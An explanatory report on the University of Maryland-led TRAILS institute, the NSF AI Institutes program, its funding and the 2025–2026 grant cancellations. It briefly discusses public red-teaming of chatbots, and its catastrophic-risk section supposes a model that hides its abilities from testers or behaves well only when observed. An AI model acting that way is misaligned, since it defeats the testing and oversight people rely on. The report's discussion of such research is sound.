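# TRAILS, the NSF AI Institutes Program and Federal Funding Politics

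## What is the AI Institutes program, and how did TRAILS become part of it?

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is a research institute led by the University of Maryland, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University as partners. Its researchers study what makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system deserve people's trust, and how people affected by these systems might help design and govern them. In May 2023, TRAILS won $20 million over five years from two federal agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NSF supports basic research and education across science and engineering, mainly through competitions judged by outside experts. NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical standards.

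The award came from the National AI Research Institutes program, which NSF leads with help from other agencies, a few companies and a foundation. Each institute is a partnership of several organizations, mostly universities, and typically receives about $20 million over five years for problems too large or too slow for an ordinary research grant. NSF expects every institute to do both "foundational" and "use-inspired" research. Foundational research produces theory and methods that do not depend on any particular application. Use-inspired research looks for problems in a real setting, such as a farm or a classroom, that existing AI methods cannot solve, so running known techniques on crop data would not qualify.

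### The legal mandate

In 2018 and 2019 the Computing Community Consortium brought together more than 100 researchers, led by Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Bart Selman of Cornell, to draw up a 20-year roadmap for AI research. The roadmap came out in August 2019 and recommended national AI research centers, according to the Computing Research Association's *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes* (2020). NSF issued the AI Institutes program's first call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), that October. Congress later wrote the program into law through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in force since January 1, 2021. The first call, the first awards and the law all date from Donald Trump's first term.

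The Act's text, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, requires an institute that concentrates on one sector, such as health, education or agriculture, to include a component on the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI research. It does not explicitly require this of an institute that concentrates on foundational science or on a challenge that cuts across sectors. The only example it gives of a cross-cutting challenge is trustworthiness, which is the subject TRAILS works on. The government's annual account of the program, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), summarizes the Act more broadly, as requiring the institutes to address those implications.

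Every institute must support the development of an AI workforce, including greater participation by historically underrepresented communities. It must also be based on a partnership of public and private organizations. Congress's list of suitable partners includes federal laboratories, startups, and civil rights and disability rights groups.

Under the Act, an initial award lasts five years. An institute may then apply for further five-year periods, which the funding agency may grant after a new merit review. Both the program and its awards are "subject to the availability of funds." Congress therefore required NSF to have the program but did not promise money to any particular institute or entitle any of them to a second term.

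### Growth and spending to 2024

NSF and the Agriculture Department's National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) announced the program's first seven institutes in August 2020. NSF funded five and NIFA two, at $20 million each, according to NIFA (2020). In 2021 NSF added 11 more for a combined $220 million, some of it from Google, Amazon, Intel and Accenture. The network then reached 40 states and the District of Columbia. The 2023 round, which included TRAILS, brought the count to 25, and two astronomy institutes raised it to 27 in 2024. FedScoop reported that the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, paid half the cost of those two. The network has grown again since, according to NSF AIVO (2025), its coordinating hub at the University of California, Davis.

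Agencies pay out each award in installments, so announced totals are a poor guide to what the government spends in a given year. The yearly figures below come from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget*, which the White House science office released in November 2024. They are in millions of dollars, by federal fiscal year. The last column shows what the president requested from Congress, not what Congress approved.

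| Agency | 2023 (actual) | 2024 (enacted) | 2025 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 64.4 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
| Agriculture (NIFA) | 40.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Defense | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Education | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| NIST | 4.7 | 1.3 | none |
| Total | 118.5 | 69.0 | 72.3 |

The program's spending fell by two-fifths, or $49.5 million, between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of timing. NIFA put $8 million into each of its five institutes in 2023 and $4 million into just two of them in 2024, which accounts for $32 million of the drop. A one-year fall in spending is therefore weak evidence of a funding cut, both for the program and for TRAILS.

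Of the 25 institutes in the government's list, TRAILS is the only one that names NIST as a funder, so most or all of NIST's $6 million for the institutes over 2023 and 2024 probably went there, though the budget tables do not break the sum down by institute. For 2025 the table shows no NIST money for the institutes. The Biden administration made that plan before the political events of 2025. The same request would have raised NIST's total spending on AI research from $51.7 million to $94.8 million, so the lack of institute funding did not reflect a retreat from AI. NIST may have finished paying its share.

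### How NSF chose TRAILS

TRAILS came out of a competition that NSF opened on October 8, 2021. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (NSF 22-502, 2021), the call for proposals, offered $140 million for about seven institutes across six themes. NSF planned to fund roughly one institute each for cybersecurity, the links between AI and brain science, climate-smart agriculture, decision making, and "Trustworthy AI", and two for education.

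The contest took about a year and a half. Teams sent short preliminary proposals by January 14, 2022, and NSF then encouraged or discouraged a full proposal from each team. Full proposals, with up to 25 pages of project description, were due on May 13. NSF scheduled video interviews with selected teams for late November and December. It planned to announce its choices around April 2023 and asked applicants to assume a start date of June 1, 2023.

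What NSF wanted under the trustworthy AI theme was quite specific. Every proposal had to cover three subjects and tie them together:

- The foundations of trust: which attributes make an AI system trustworthy, and why people trust it or don't.
- The building of trustworthy systems, meaning systems that are reliable, transparent and accountable, and that can recognize when a task is beyond them.
- Ethical and societal considerations, including the values of the different social, economic, ethnic and racial groups that a single system may affect.

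NSF also asked for sound methods of measurement in all three areas. NIST offered partial funding and wanted a research partner to help develop benchmarks, test environments and certification methods. Under the terms of the competition, partner agencies such as NIST transfer their contribution to NSF, which makes and manages the award, so NIST does not run a separate grant to TRAILS.

The specification also included social aims. The theme description listed "broad and equitable stakeholder involvement" as something trustworthy systems need. Applicants in every theme, including cybersecurity and brain science, had to submit a plan for increasing the participation of women, minorities and people with disabilities at all levels of the institute, and reviewers scored proposals partly on these plans. TRAILS emphasized marginalized communities more than most, but the government had asked every applicant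 for some version of this emphasis.

On May 4, 2023, NSF announced the seven winners, and TRAILS was the one for trustworthy AI. The round cost $140 million, as expected, and brought total investment in the program to nearly half a billion dollars. Laurie Locascio, then director of NIST, said in a NIST statement that her agency was interested because the ability to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy, and how it affects individuals and communities, was still limited.

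### The people and the plan

Hal Daumé III, a professor of computer science at Maryland, became director of the institute and lead investigator on the award. The founding announcement, the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), gives his view that people can both "overtrust" and "undertrust" AI. They overtrust it when they rely on it for things it cannot do, and may end up handing power to systems that do not serve their interests. They undertrust it when they avoid a system that would have helped them. On this view, the aim is to match people's trust to what a system merits, which does not always mean increasing it.

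The same announcement stated the mission in broader and more political terms. TRAILS would shift AI from a practice driven mainly by technological innovation to one based on ethics, human rights and input from "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized".

The award abstract, reproduced in the grants database HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, formally states the plan. It opens by arguing that the results of current AI systems are hard to trust because developers build the systems in ways that outsiders cannot see into. The systems can also do harm, particularly to communities that had no part in developing them. Because people will be slower to adopt technology they cannot trust, the abstract argues for including the groups that stand to gain or lose, both for fairness and because innovation depends on it.

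One goal of TRAILS was to find ways to change how developers design and build AI, so that communities can make informed choices about whether to adopt it. The other was to develop best practices for industry and government that encourage innovation while keeping communities safe, engaged and informed. To learn what people fear and expect from AI, the institute planned to involve groups ranging from schools to congressional staff.

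The research falls into four "thrusts", each with its own leader in 2023:

- **Social values**, under Katie Shilton, a Maryland scholar of technology ethics. This thrust brings affected people into every stage of AI development so that the resulting systems reflect their values. Its main method is participatory design, in which researchers design a system together with the people who will use it or feel its effects.
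- **Technical design**, under Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist. The work here is on algorithms that promote transparency, and on tools that make AI systems more robust and help both developers and users understand how they operate.
- **Socio-technical perceptions**, under David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington. His group would create new ways of measuring how well people can interpret an AI system and the explanations it gives. It would borrow from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures attitudes and mental traits, and from controlled experiments.
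- **Governance**, under Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington. This thrust documents and analyzes the rules for data and technology, as a basis for regulating platforms and AI. Ethnographers, who study groups by observing them closely, would also examine TRAILS and its partners to see how technical choices end up affecting governance.

Virginia Byrne of Morgan State would lead community projects on AI and education, and Valerie Reyna of Cornell would contribute her expertise in human judgment. The universities had unequal roles. Maryland holds the award, George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023) calls that university a co-leader, and Maryland's announcement describes Cornell's role as supporting.

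TRAILS planned to apply this research to systems that spread information, such as social media platforms, and to energy-intensive systems, for which the abstract gives autonomous systems as the example. The pairing looks a little odd, and the abstract does not explain it.

The education plans range from secondary school to courses for executives. They focus especially on access to basic AI education for historically marginalized and minoritized groups, whose members the institute also intended to recruit and keep in the field. Participation is thus both a research method in the first thrust and a goal of the teaching, so it would be hard to remove without changing the project itself.

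### How the money arrives

NSF funds TRAILS through a cooperative agreement, a form of award in which the agency stays involved in the work. The agreement runs from June 1, 2023 to May 31, 2028. The $20 million is the total NSF expects to provide over that period. At any moment, the university can count on only the obligated amount, which is the money the government has legally committed so far.

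NSF commits the money in installments, the first when the award begins. The institute submits a progress report at least 90 days before the current budget period ends. NSF then reviews the past year and the plans for the next, sometimes with a site visit and outside evaluators. Under the 2021 call, NSF assesses the quality of the research, the education work, the efforts to broaden participation and the transfer of knowledge to outsiders. If NSF is satisfied and has the funds, a grants officer can amend the agreement to add another installment. Only a grants officer can commit the money, regardless of any encouragement from program staff.

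TRAILS started with $2.25 million obligated, according to HigherGov. The University of Maryland's project page, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, lists $7.6 million awarded to date against the $20 million total. NSF funds the award in installments, so a gap of that kind is normal partway through. This arrangement leaves the institute exposed, because NSF can withhold or delay the next installment as well as cancel the award. A missed installment would hurt an institute with salaries to pay almost as quickly as a cancellation.

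## How does TRAILS differ from the other institutes?

Most of the institutes study AI for a particular purpose, such as growing crops or teaching children, while TRAILS studies when people should trust AI and how society should govern it. According to the institutes' official descriptions, few others focus on this subject. Many do care about trust, ethics or public participation, however, so TRAILS is less unusual than its subject alone would suggest.

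### Sorting the institutes

In November 2024 the National Science and Technology Council published descriptions of 25 institutes. The table below sorts them by what each one mainly sets out to understand or improve, and counts each institute once. Methods and example uses do not affect the sorting, so an institute that develops general optimization techniques and tests them on supply chains counts under computing.

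The third column adds five institutes missing from the 2024 list. They are the two astronomy institutes in an NSF booklet on the program, the institutes for materials and for AI assistants that NSF AIVO described in 2025, and a rehabilitation institute from 2026. The counts include institutes whose awards have since ended.

| Main subject | 2024 list | Added | What the institutes study |
|---|---|---|---|
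| Computing methods and infrastructure | 8 | 0 | Machine learning theory, optimization (two), control of physical systems, networks (two), cybersecurity, shared computing for scientists |
| An industry or service | 6 | 2 | Farming and food (five), care of older adults; added: mental health, rehabilitation |
| Education | 5 | 0 | Adult online learning, story-based lessons, speech and language screening, persistence and collaboration, group work |
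| A natural science | 4 | 3 | Physics, chemistry, neuroscience, weather and oceans; added: astronomy (two), materials |
| Society | 2 | 0 | Trust in AI and its governance (TRAILS), public decision making (AI-SDM) |
| Total | 25 | 5 | |

A few of these placements are debatable. The AI Institute for Societal Decision Making (AI-SDM) works mainly on disasters and public health, so a stricter reader could move it to the services, leaving TRAILS alone in its category. A more generous reader could move the AI assistants institute into the society group, because its researchers also ask which assistants ought to exist. Depending on these choices, between one and three of the 30 institutes, always including TRAILS, are mainly about society.

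Social concerns appear throughout the list, however. A Duke University institute on edge computing, which means processing data close to where devices collect it, has legal scholars and psychologists on its team. An agricultural institute in Washington State involves farmers and farm workers in developing its tools. The University of Colorado's institute on classroom AI holds workshops where high school students tell researchers what they want and don't want its software to do. This method, called participatory design, is also central to TRAILS's first research area.

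Of the 25 descriptions, only the one for TRAILS presents the governance of AI itself as a research subject. The institute plans to find out which policies can keep AI trustworthy.

### The closest comparisons

Four other institutes come close to TRAILS in name or subject. AI2ES, at the University of Oklahoma, works on trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceans. Carnegie Mellon University leads AI-SDM. Brown University (2025) announced the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), whose motivating use is mental and behavioral health. UDaily's *UD to Lead $21.5 Million NSF National AI Institute* describes the newest, the AI Institute for Human-AI Cooperation (HAIC).

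| Institute | Main question | Disciplines | Partners include | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS (Maryland, 2023) | What makes AI deserve trust, and which policies sustain that trust? | Computer science, law, public policy, social science, education | George Washington, Morgan State, Cornell; NASA, Google, Army Research Lab | NSF, NIST |
| AI2ES (Oklahoma, 2020) | How can AI forecasts of dangerous weather become reliable and useful? | AI; weather, climate and ocean science | National Center for Atmospheric Research, six universities and colleges; federal weather agencies, Nvidia | NSF |
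| AI-SDM (Carnegie Mellon, 2023) | How can AI improve public decisions in emergencies? | AI, social science | Harvard, Howard, Navajo Technical University; American Red Cross, health departments | NSF |
| ARIA (Brown, 2025) | How can AI assistants respond safely to the person using them? | AI, cognitive science, law, philosophy, education | Dartmouth, New York University, Data and Society; National Institutes of Health, Google | NSF, Capital One |
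| HAIC (Delaware, 2026) | How can AI work as a teammate for therapists and patients? | AI, physical therapy, robotics, neuroscience, ethics | Delaware State, Pennsylvania, Florida, Princeton | NSF |

AI2ES has the strongest claim to overlap with TRAILS, since its full name includes "trustworthy AI". The National Science and Technology Council describes the institute's goal as improving the accuracy and reliability, "or trustworthiness", of the AI behind important weather models. Its researchers also study what leads professionals, such as forecasters and emergency managers, to trust AI. The Oklahoma institute therefore does study trust, but only within a single application.

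That application makes the problem easier because a forecaster who relied on an AI warning can find out the next day whether the storm came. TRAILS often works on questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether an AI-generated picture copies an artist's work or what a city owes its residents when it starts using AI. People disagree about what a good result would be, so TRAILS has to study their values and the rules for settling disagreements as well as the system's accuracy. The two institutes can help each other, and NSF's booklet lists AI2ES as one of TRAILS's collaborators.

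AI-SDM uses AI to help society make decisions, while TRAILS studies how society should make decisions about AI. Carnegie Mellon's researchers build models that simulate the effects of different choices and recommend one to an emergency manager or a health official. The booklet credits them with a 30% improvement in patients' engagement with maternal health services, and with using drones to map disaster zones that people could not reach. Trust matters to AI-SDM because officials and the public have to act on its recommendations.

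ARIA is more like TRAILS. Ellie Pavlick, the Brown computer scientist who leads it, does not assume that every possible mental health system should be built, because some would do more harm than good. Legal scholars and philosophers will help her team work out which ones are worth building. But ARIA also plans to develop the technology, starting with assistants that understand cause and effect and the user's state. Pavlick imagines, for example, a system that uses smartwatch data to nudge the wearer toward a goal.

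HAIC differs most from TRAILS, despite its broad name. It plans to make "digital twins", computer models of individual patients that let a therapist test movements before trying them on the person. Much of the work will take place in a Delaware clinic that handles more than 30,000 patient visits a year. The University of Florida's team will work on brain-computer interfaces, according to the university's *UF researchers join new NSF-funded AI institute*. HAIC would succeed by helping patients walk better, with trust between therapist and machine as a means to that end.

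### What TRAILS researchers do in practice

TRAILS pays for many of its projects with seed grants, which are small awards from its own budget to start a line of research. Recent grants have been for $160,000 or less, so the projects' findings will be preliminary, but the projects do show what it means to study trust as a subject in its own right.

One of these projects concerns red teaming, in which people try to find an AI system's weak spots by making it misbehave. Companies usually leave this to experts. Lovely-Frances Domingo, Maria Isabel Magaña Arango, Sander Schulhoff and Daniel Greene of Maryland plan to open it to the public through competitions, according to Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*. They want to learn how social and situational factors affect people's trust in generative AI, and whether taking part changes participants'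 trust.

Volunteers for such events exist. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a NIST pilot from late 2024 that any adult living in the United States could join. It enrolled 457 people, who tried to get as many rule-breaking answers as they could out of three language models. (NIST's program is also called ARIA, for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, but it is separate from Brown's institute.)

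Amateur testing has a less encouraging effect on the testers. Jan Tolsdorf, Michelle Mazurek, Adam Aviv and their colleagues studied 254 users who held 551 open-ended conversations with a chatbot. TRAILS funded the work from its first round of seed grants, and a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing accepted the results for its June 2026 meeting. The main finding, according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, is that people's trust in the chatbot rose after they tried and failed to break it, whether or not they had noticed a problem.

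The participants tended to look for glaring faults, such as political favoritism or instructions for committing a crime. When they found none, many took that as proof that the chatbot was reliable in general and overlooked subtler faults like implicit bias. A professional tone, fast answers and the mere presence of citations also reassured them. Helpful conversation built trust quickly too, so the failed attacks may account for only part of the rise.

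This finding is awkward for an institute committed to public participation. Daumé warns against "overtrust", and a badly designed public event could produce it in people who believe they have checked the system themselves. Tolsdorf thinks lay users lack effective strategies for probing a model. He, Aviv and Mazurek have since received a second grant to build open-source auditing software that would let people and organizations test a language model for the properties that matter in their setting. It is unclear whether better tools would also correct the misplaced confidence.

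A second project extends the study of trust to copyright cases. These cases often depend on whether two works are "substantially similar", and AI companies often defend their use of copyrighted material by arguing that they transformed it into something new. Valerie Reyna and Sarah Edelson of Cornell and Robert Brauneis of George Washington University study how potential jurors judge similarity and transformation. Participants in their experiments read descriptions of copyright cases, some involving works that share an overall concept and feel and others involving works that share surface details.

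The researchers also vary how they explain what the computer did to the original. They then measure whether participants see the works as similar, whether they think the new work transforms the old one, and how much they trust the process described to them. Lawyers on both sides will want to know if the wording of a technical explanation can change a juror's mind about the same two works. Judges resolve many copyright disputes before a jury hears them, so the findings would apply to only some cases. Maryland Today described the design in 2025, when the project was starting and had no findings.

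TRAILS chose two more projects of this kind in 2026. In one, Joseph Dunne of George Washington and Katie Shilton and Jwan Khisro of Maryland are studying how local governments turn broad principles about AI into everyday practice. They will use case studies in Maryland and Washington, D.C., to examine how officials define trustworthy AI, involve the public in decisions, and handle accountability problems. The team hopes to produce guidance for cities and counties across the country. Two neighboring jurisdictions are a narrow base for national advice, though case studies can reveal obstacles that a survey would miss.

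The other project is about how people react when AI fails. David Broniatowski and Reyna will draw on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near harm from AI systems. They want to explain why people react differently to the same failure, and they suspect people's values shape whom they blame and how much risk they see. They will also test whether explanations tailored to different worldviews rebuild trust better than technical detail does.

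This carries some risk, because an explanation that fits a person's values might restore their trust in a system that is no safer than before. To serve the institute's stated aim, the study would have to measure whether trust returns when the system merits it, not just whether trust rises overall.

Some TRAILS projects resemble the work of other institutes. Nan Wu and Peng Wei of George Washington University are making AI for autonomous drones faster and more dependable in cities, engineering work that several other institutes could have funded. Another team is studying how people used news, social networks, government updates and language models when deciding whether to flee the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, a project AI-SDM could easily have taken on. TRAILS chooses many applications, and no single one defines it.

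### Does the agenda address catastrophic risk?

People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk from advanced AI have a serious objection to TRAILS's focus on fairness, participation and public confidence. They think the main danger is that a very capable system could escape human control or help someone kill on a large scale. A company could consult every affected community and still release a model that conceals its abilities from testers or helps a terrorist make a biological weapon.

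TRAILS's own chatbot study somewhat supports the objection. If ordinary users overlook implicit bias in a chatbot they are trying to break, they are unlikely to catch a model that behaves well only when observed, so how much people trust a system is weak evidence of what it will do.

The institute's usual case for participation does not really answer this point. According to NSF's booklet, TRAILS researchers believe there can be no trust or accountability in AI unless a wide range of people help shape it. Their case rests largely on the worry that people will be slow to adopt AI they distrust, but someone who expects advanced AI to be dangerous may be content with slow adoption.

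A better reply is that participation can improve testing. Michael Madaio, a Google researcher, made a version of this argument at the institute's March 2026 conference, as reported in GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026). Evaluators may judge an AI image of an unfamiliar culture accurate because it shows a landmark from the right country, and miss errors that would be obvious to people who live there. Madaio and his colleagues held workshops in three South Asian countries, which produced five new measures of quality. Participation could also improve tests for dangerous AI abilities, since a virologist may recognize a hazard that a computer scientist would miss. But that requires specialists, and the communities TRAILS most wants to include are mostly not chosen for such expertise.

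The governance research has a more direct connection. Zoe Szajnfarber, an engineering professor at George Washington, observes that many rules for AI focus on the model or its data. Fields that have managed safety for longer do so in layers, with different people responsible for different risks. She is mapping how some of those fields do this to see what AI governance can borrow. Technical methods for detecting a dangerous model are little use unless someone has the duty and authority to act on the result, so this work could matter for catastrophic risks as well as everyday ones. TRAILS also took a leading role in the University of Maryland's contribution to a national AI safety consortium, according to the university's *UMD Joins National Consortium Dedicated to Improving AI Trustworthiness and Safety*.

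Some TRAILS members do technical research on the critics' own subject. News items from TRAILS cover security threats to AI agents that browse the web, a Maryland framework for testing the safety of a new Meta model, and an award to Furong Huang, a Maryland computer scientist, to study evasive behavior in AI. Evasion is closely tied to the worry about losing control of AI, because people cannot correct behavior they cannot reliably observe. However, Huang's award came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on catastrophic AI risk, so it is better evidence of what the institute's members can do than of what the federal award pays for.

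The critics are mostly right about the center of the agenda, but wrong if they conclude that none of it is relevant. Their complaint also applies well beyond TRAILS, because none of the 25 official descriptions mentions loss of control or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and TRAILS proposed roughly what NSF's 2021 call requested.

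## Why did the federal politics of 2025 and 2026 put TRAILS at risk?

From January 2025, the Trump administration canceled research whose subject or outlook it disapproved of, and several of TRAILS's aims were close to its description of such research. Separately, the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. AI was one of the administration's priorities throughout, which gave TRAILS some protection, but this protected its technical research more than its work with communities.

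### The Cruz list

The search for objectionable grants began in Congress in October 2024, when Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a staff report on NSF's spending under President Biden. Cruz argued that the Biden administration had told agencies in its first week to build diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) into all federally funded research, and that NSF responded by funding political activism of doubtful scientific value. His staff counted 3,483 grants, worth more than $2.05 billion, that they thought promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives". They sorted the grants into five categories (status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice), according to the committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research*.

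Some of Cruz's examples do have an openly political purpose. A Georgia Tech researcher received $99,791 for a project to disrupt "racialized privilege" in science classrooms. In February 2025 Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released the full list of grants. He also asked for "significant scrutiny" of those grants, according to the committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*.

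The committee's claim that more than a quarter of all NSF spending went to such projects cannot be right as stated. NSF's budget was about $9 billion a year, so a quarter of one year's budget is more than the $2.05 billion that Cruz's staff found over more than three years. In an April 2025 rebuttal, House Science Committee Democrats found that the Cruz report's yearly totals for NSF covered only part of the agency's funding.

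Committee staff built the list by searching the descriptions of projects that began between January 2021 and April 2024 for 699 terms, according to ProPublica. The terms included "women", "diversify" and "socioeconomic". *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026), from the University of Florida College of Education, lists others, such as "institutional" and "traumatic". The staff cleared a grant if a keyword came up only once. They read fewer than half of the remaining grants and judged that the search had wrongly flagged 2% of those they read.

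Outsiders found many more mistakes. ProPublica found a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved, which the search had apparently picked up because the plants "diversify" and the team included a "female" scientist. Another project, on sensors for infectious diseases, used "POC" to mean "point of care", which the committee's staff apparently read as "people of color". ProPublica used an AI model to look for grants with no visible link to Cruz's themes, so its examples show that the list contained bad errors, but not how common they were.

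A blogger's random sample gives a better idea of the error rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* classifies 100 listed grants by their summaries, rating 40 "woke", 20 borderline and 40 not woke at all. These are one person's ratings, and with a sample of 100 the true share of "woke" grants could easily be as low as 30% or as high as 50%. The post agrees with Cruz, however, that the government had funded some very poor work of the kind he described.

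Most of the grants he thought were wrongly listed funded ordinary science, with a sentence added about outreach to women or minorities. Scientists had a legal reason to write such sentences. Since 2010 the law has required NSF to consider each project's "broader impacts", and Congress listed wider participation by women and underrepresented groups as one of seven goals.

This defense helps TRAILS less than it helps most grant holders. A botanist can say that the flagged words have nothing to do with her research, but at TRAILS, involving marginalized communities is a research method. Someone who shared Cruz's views and read the award carefully might well have objected to it, so a more accurate search would not necessarily have made TRAILS safer.

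TRAILS's position is closer to that of Dominic Boyer, an anthropologist at Rice University whose $750,000 project on flooding in Houston was on the list. The keywords may have come from NSF's own description of the funding program, which the agency wrote during Trump's first term, though Boyer at first assumed his project was listed because of his work with lower-income Hispanic, Black and Asian neighborhoods. TRAILS also wrote its proposal for a call in which NSF asked for social aims.

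TRAILS's award, NSF number 2229885, may be on the list, but this is unconfirmed. Anyone can check the public database. The award began in June 2023, within the period the staff searched. TRAILS also planned to reach "historically" marginalized groups, and "historically" was one of the search terms. These facts don't prove that the award is on the list, because the staff did not keep every grant that matched a term.

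### From keywords to cancellations

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end their DEI programs and to identify grantees who had received money for DEI work since Biden took office. On January 27 the White House budget office paused federal grants. For about a week, NSF blocked award holders from drawing on money it had already committed to them, according to the House Democrats. NSF staff also began reviewing about 10,000 grants that contained certain keywords. The Democrats found that all of the agency's keywords also appeared in the Cruz report.

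NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, set out the new policy on April 18, 2025. Efforts to widen participation in science had to "create opportunities for all Americans everywhere" and could not favor some groups at the expense of others. Research whose impact was limited to groups defined by a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, no longer fit NSF's priorities. *Updates on priorities* (National Science Foundation, 2025), the guidance published with his statement, also ruled out research to combat "misinformation" or "disinformation" if the research could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. NSF said in answer to a question about research centers that its rules on participation applied to "all current and future NSF awards".

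NSF began canceling awards at about the same time. A program director at the agency told The New York Times (2025) that most of the first cancellations came from its divisions for research on learning and for equity in science education. Noam Ross, who helped compile a public record of more than 100 canceled awards, said that many had been on Cruz's list. NSF allowed no appeals, reasoning that there was nothing to dispute because it was not accusing anyone of breaking the rules.

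TRAILS also had reason to worry about a freeze on NSF funding. *More Funding Cuts and Uncertainty at NSF* (2025), in The California Tech, relays a *Nature* report that NSF staff were told that spring to "stop awarding all funding actions until further notice". The order covered additional money for existing projects as well as new grants. TRAILS's award year starts on June 1, so the freeze came shortly before its next installment would normally have been due.

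In July 2026 court filings, NSF stated that it had used a keyword list based on the Cruz report to pick grants to cancel, according to Higher Ed Dive. The filings were part of a lawsuit by University of California researchers. NSF also used an internal search tool that generated related terms. It gave the court a list of the grants it had canceled this way but did not specify which words had led to each cancellation.

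The researchers' motion, *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), quotes facts that the government agreed to in that case. NSF admitted that it selected grants that expressed, "or were presumed to express," viewpoints the administration disfavored. It also admitted that it used general criteria instead of assessing each project's performance, and that it notified recipients by form letter. It agreed that it had not considered how far researchers had come to depend on the money, and that no recipient had violated the terms of their grant.

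These admissions are hard to reconcile with NSF's 2025 guidance, in which the agency told researchers that "There is not a list of words" to avoid. The admissions concern only grants to the University of California, but NSF probably used much the same method elsewhere.

The titles of the canceled NSF grants suggest which words the search tended to pick out. The plaintiffs cite a count in which 238 titles contained "equity", 111 "community", 103 "diversity" or "diverse", and 46 "justice". The full name of TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, contains none of these words. This may have helped if officials were skimming titles, but a search of the award's description would have found many references to communities.

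### How TRAILS's aims compare with the new criteria

The table below compares TRAILS's published aims with NSF's guidance from 2025. The last column is a judgment about how well the aims fit the guidance, not a record of any decision by NSF.

| TRAILS's aim | NSF's position in 2025 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Involve marginalized communities in the design and governance of AI | Research with impact limited to groups defined by race, sex or similar characteristics is not a priority | Poor for such groups; better for groups defined by place or occupation |
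| Recruit people from minoritized groups and keep them in the field | Recruitment and outreach must be open to all Americans; projects may reach particular groups only as part of a broader effort | Poor, unless TRAILS opens the activities to everyone |
| Study systems that spread information, such as social media | No support for research meant to combat misinformation in ways that could infringe free speech | Depends on the project's purpose |
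| Analyze the rules for data and AI | No specific restriction | Neutral |
| Make AI systems more transparent and robust | AI is an administration priority | Good |
| Work with Morgan State, a historically Black university | Researchers may still work with minority-serving institutions | Good |

The worst conflict was over recruitment. TRAILS had promised to bring particular groups into AI, and NSF now objected to programs that favored particular groups. The institute could reduce the conflict by opening its courses and events to everyone. NSF still allowed efforts to widen participation by geography, income or type of college, provided they did not indirectly favor or exclude people by race or sex.

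Participatory design conflicted less clearly with the rules. NSF would still support studies of people with a protected characteristic if that characteristic was intrinsic to the research question, the study filled an important gap in knowledge, and its focus was not on widening participation in science. One of NSF's examples was technology for people with disabilities. By that standard, TRAILS could probably test whether an AI system fails more often for blind users. It would have more trouble justifying a project whose main purpose was to give a racial minority more influence over AI, a purpose close to the mission TRAILS described in 2023.

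The rule on misinformation was also open to interpretation. TRAILS studies why people trust what a chatbot tells them, which does not require anyone to suppress speech. A tool that labeled false political posts would be in much more danger, but an official who relied on keywords might not notice the difference.

TRAILS had a legal argument for keeping a participation program. The law that established the AI Institutes program requires every institute to support wider participation by historically underrepresented communities. NSF said in its guidance that it would keep such elements where a law explicitly required them, as long as the projects did not favor or exclude anyone on the basis of a protected characteristic. The version TRAILS had proposed may not have met that condition.

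### What the courts have decided

Grant holders now have a stronger case against cancellation than they did in 2025, but the rulings help them less if an agency delays an installment or declines to renew an award.

The first lawsuits against NSF failed to pause its funding cuts. A group of states sued on May 28, 2025 over more than $1.4 billion in terminated funding. They failed to win a preliminary injunction on August 1 and dropped the case later that month, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *NSF Funding*. Educational groups and unions filed a second suit in June, arguing that NSF had acted arbitrarily and had overridden Congress's control of spending, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*. A federal court in Washington declined to halt the cuts while that case proceeded, The Guardian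 (2025) reported.

The University of California researchers had more success in court. On June 23, 2025, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ordered NSF and two other agencies to reinstate grants across the university's campuses, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, a timeline by one of the law firms that represent the researchers. The Ninth Circuit upheld part of her order in May 2026 in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). The court found that the researchers would probably succeed in showing that the government had violated the First Amendment by canceling grants because of the views it thought they expressed. It reversed the relief for a separate group of grants.

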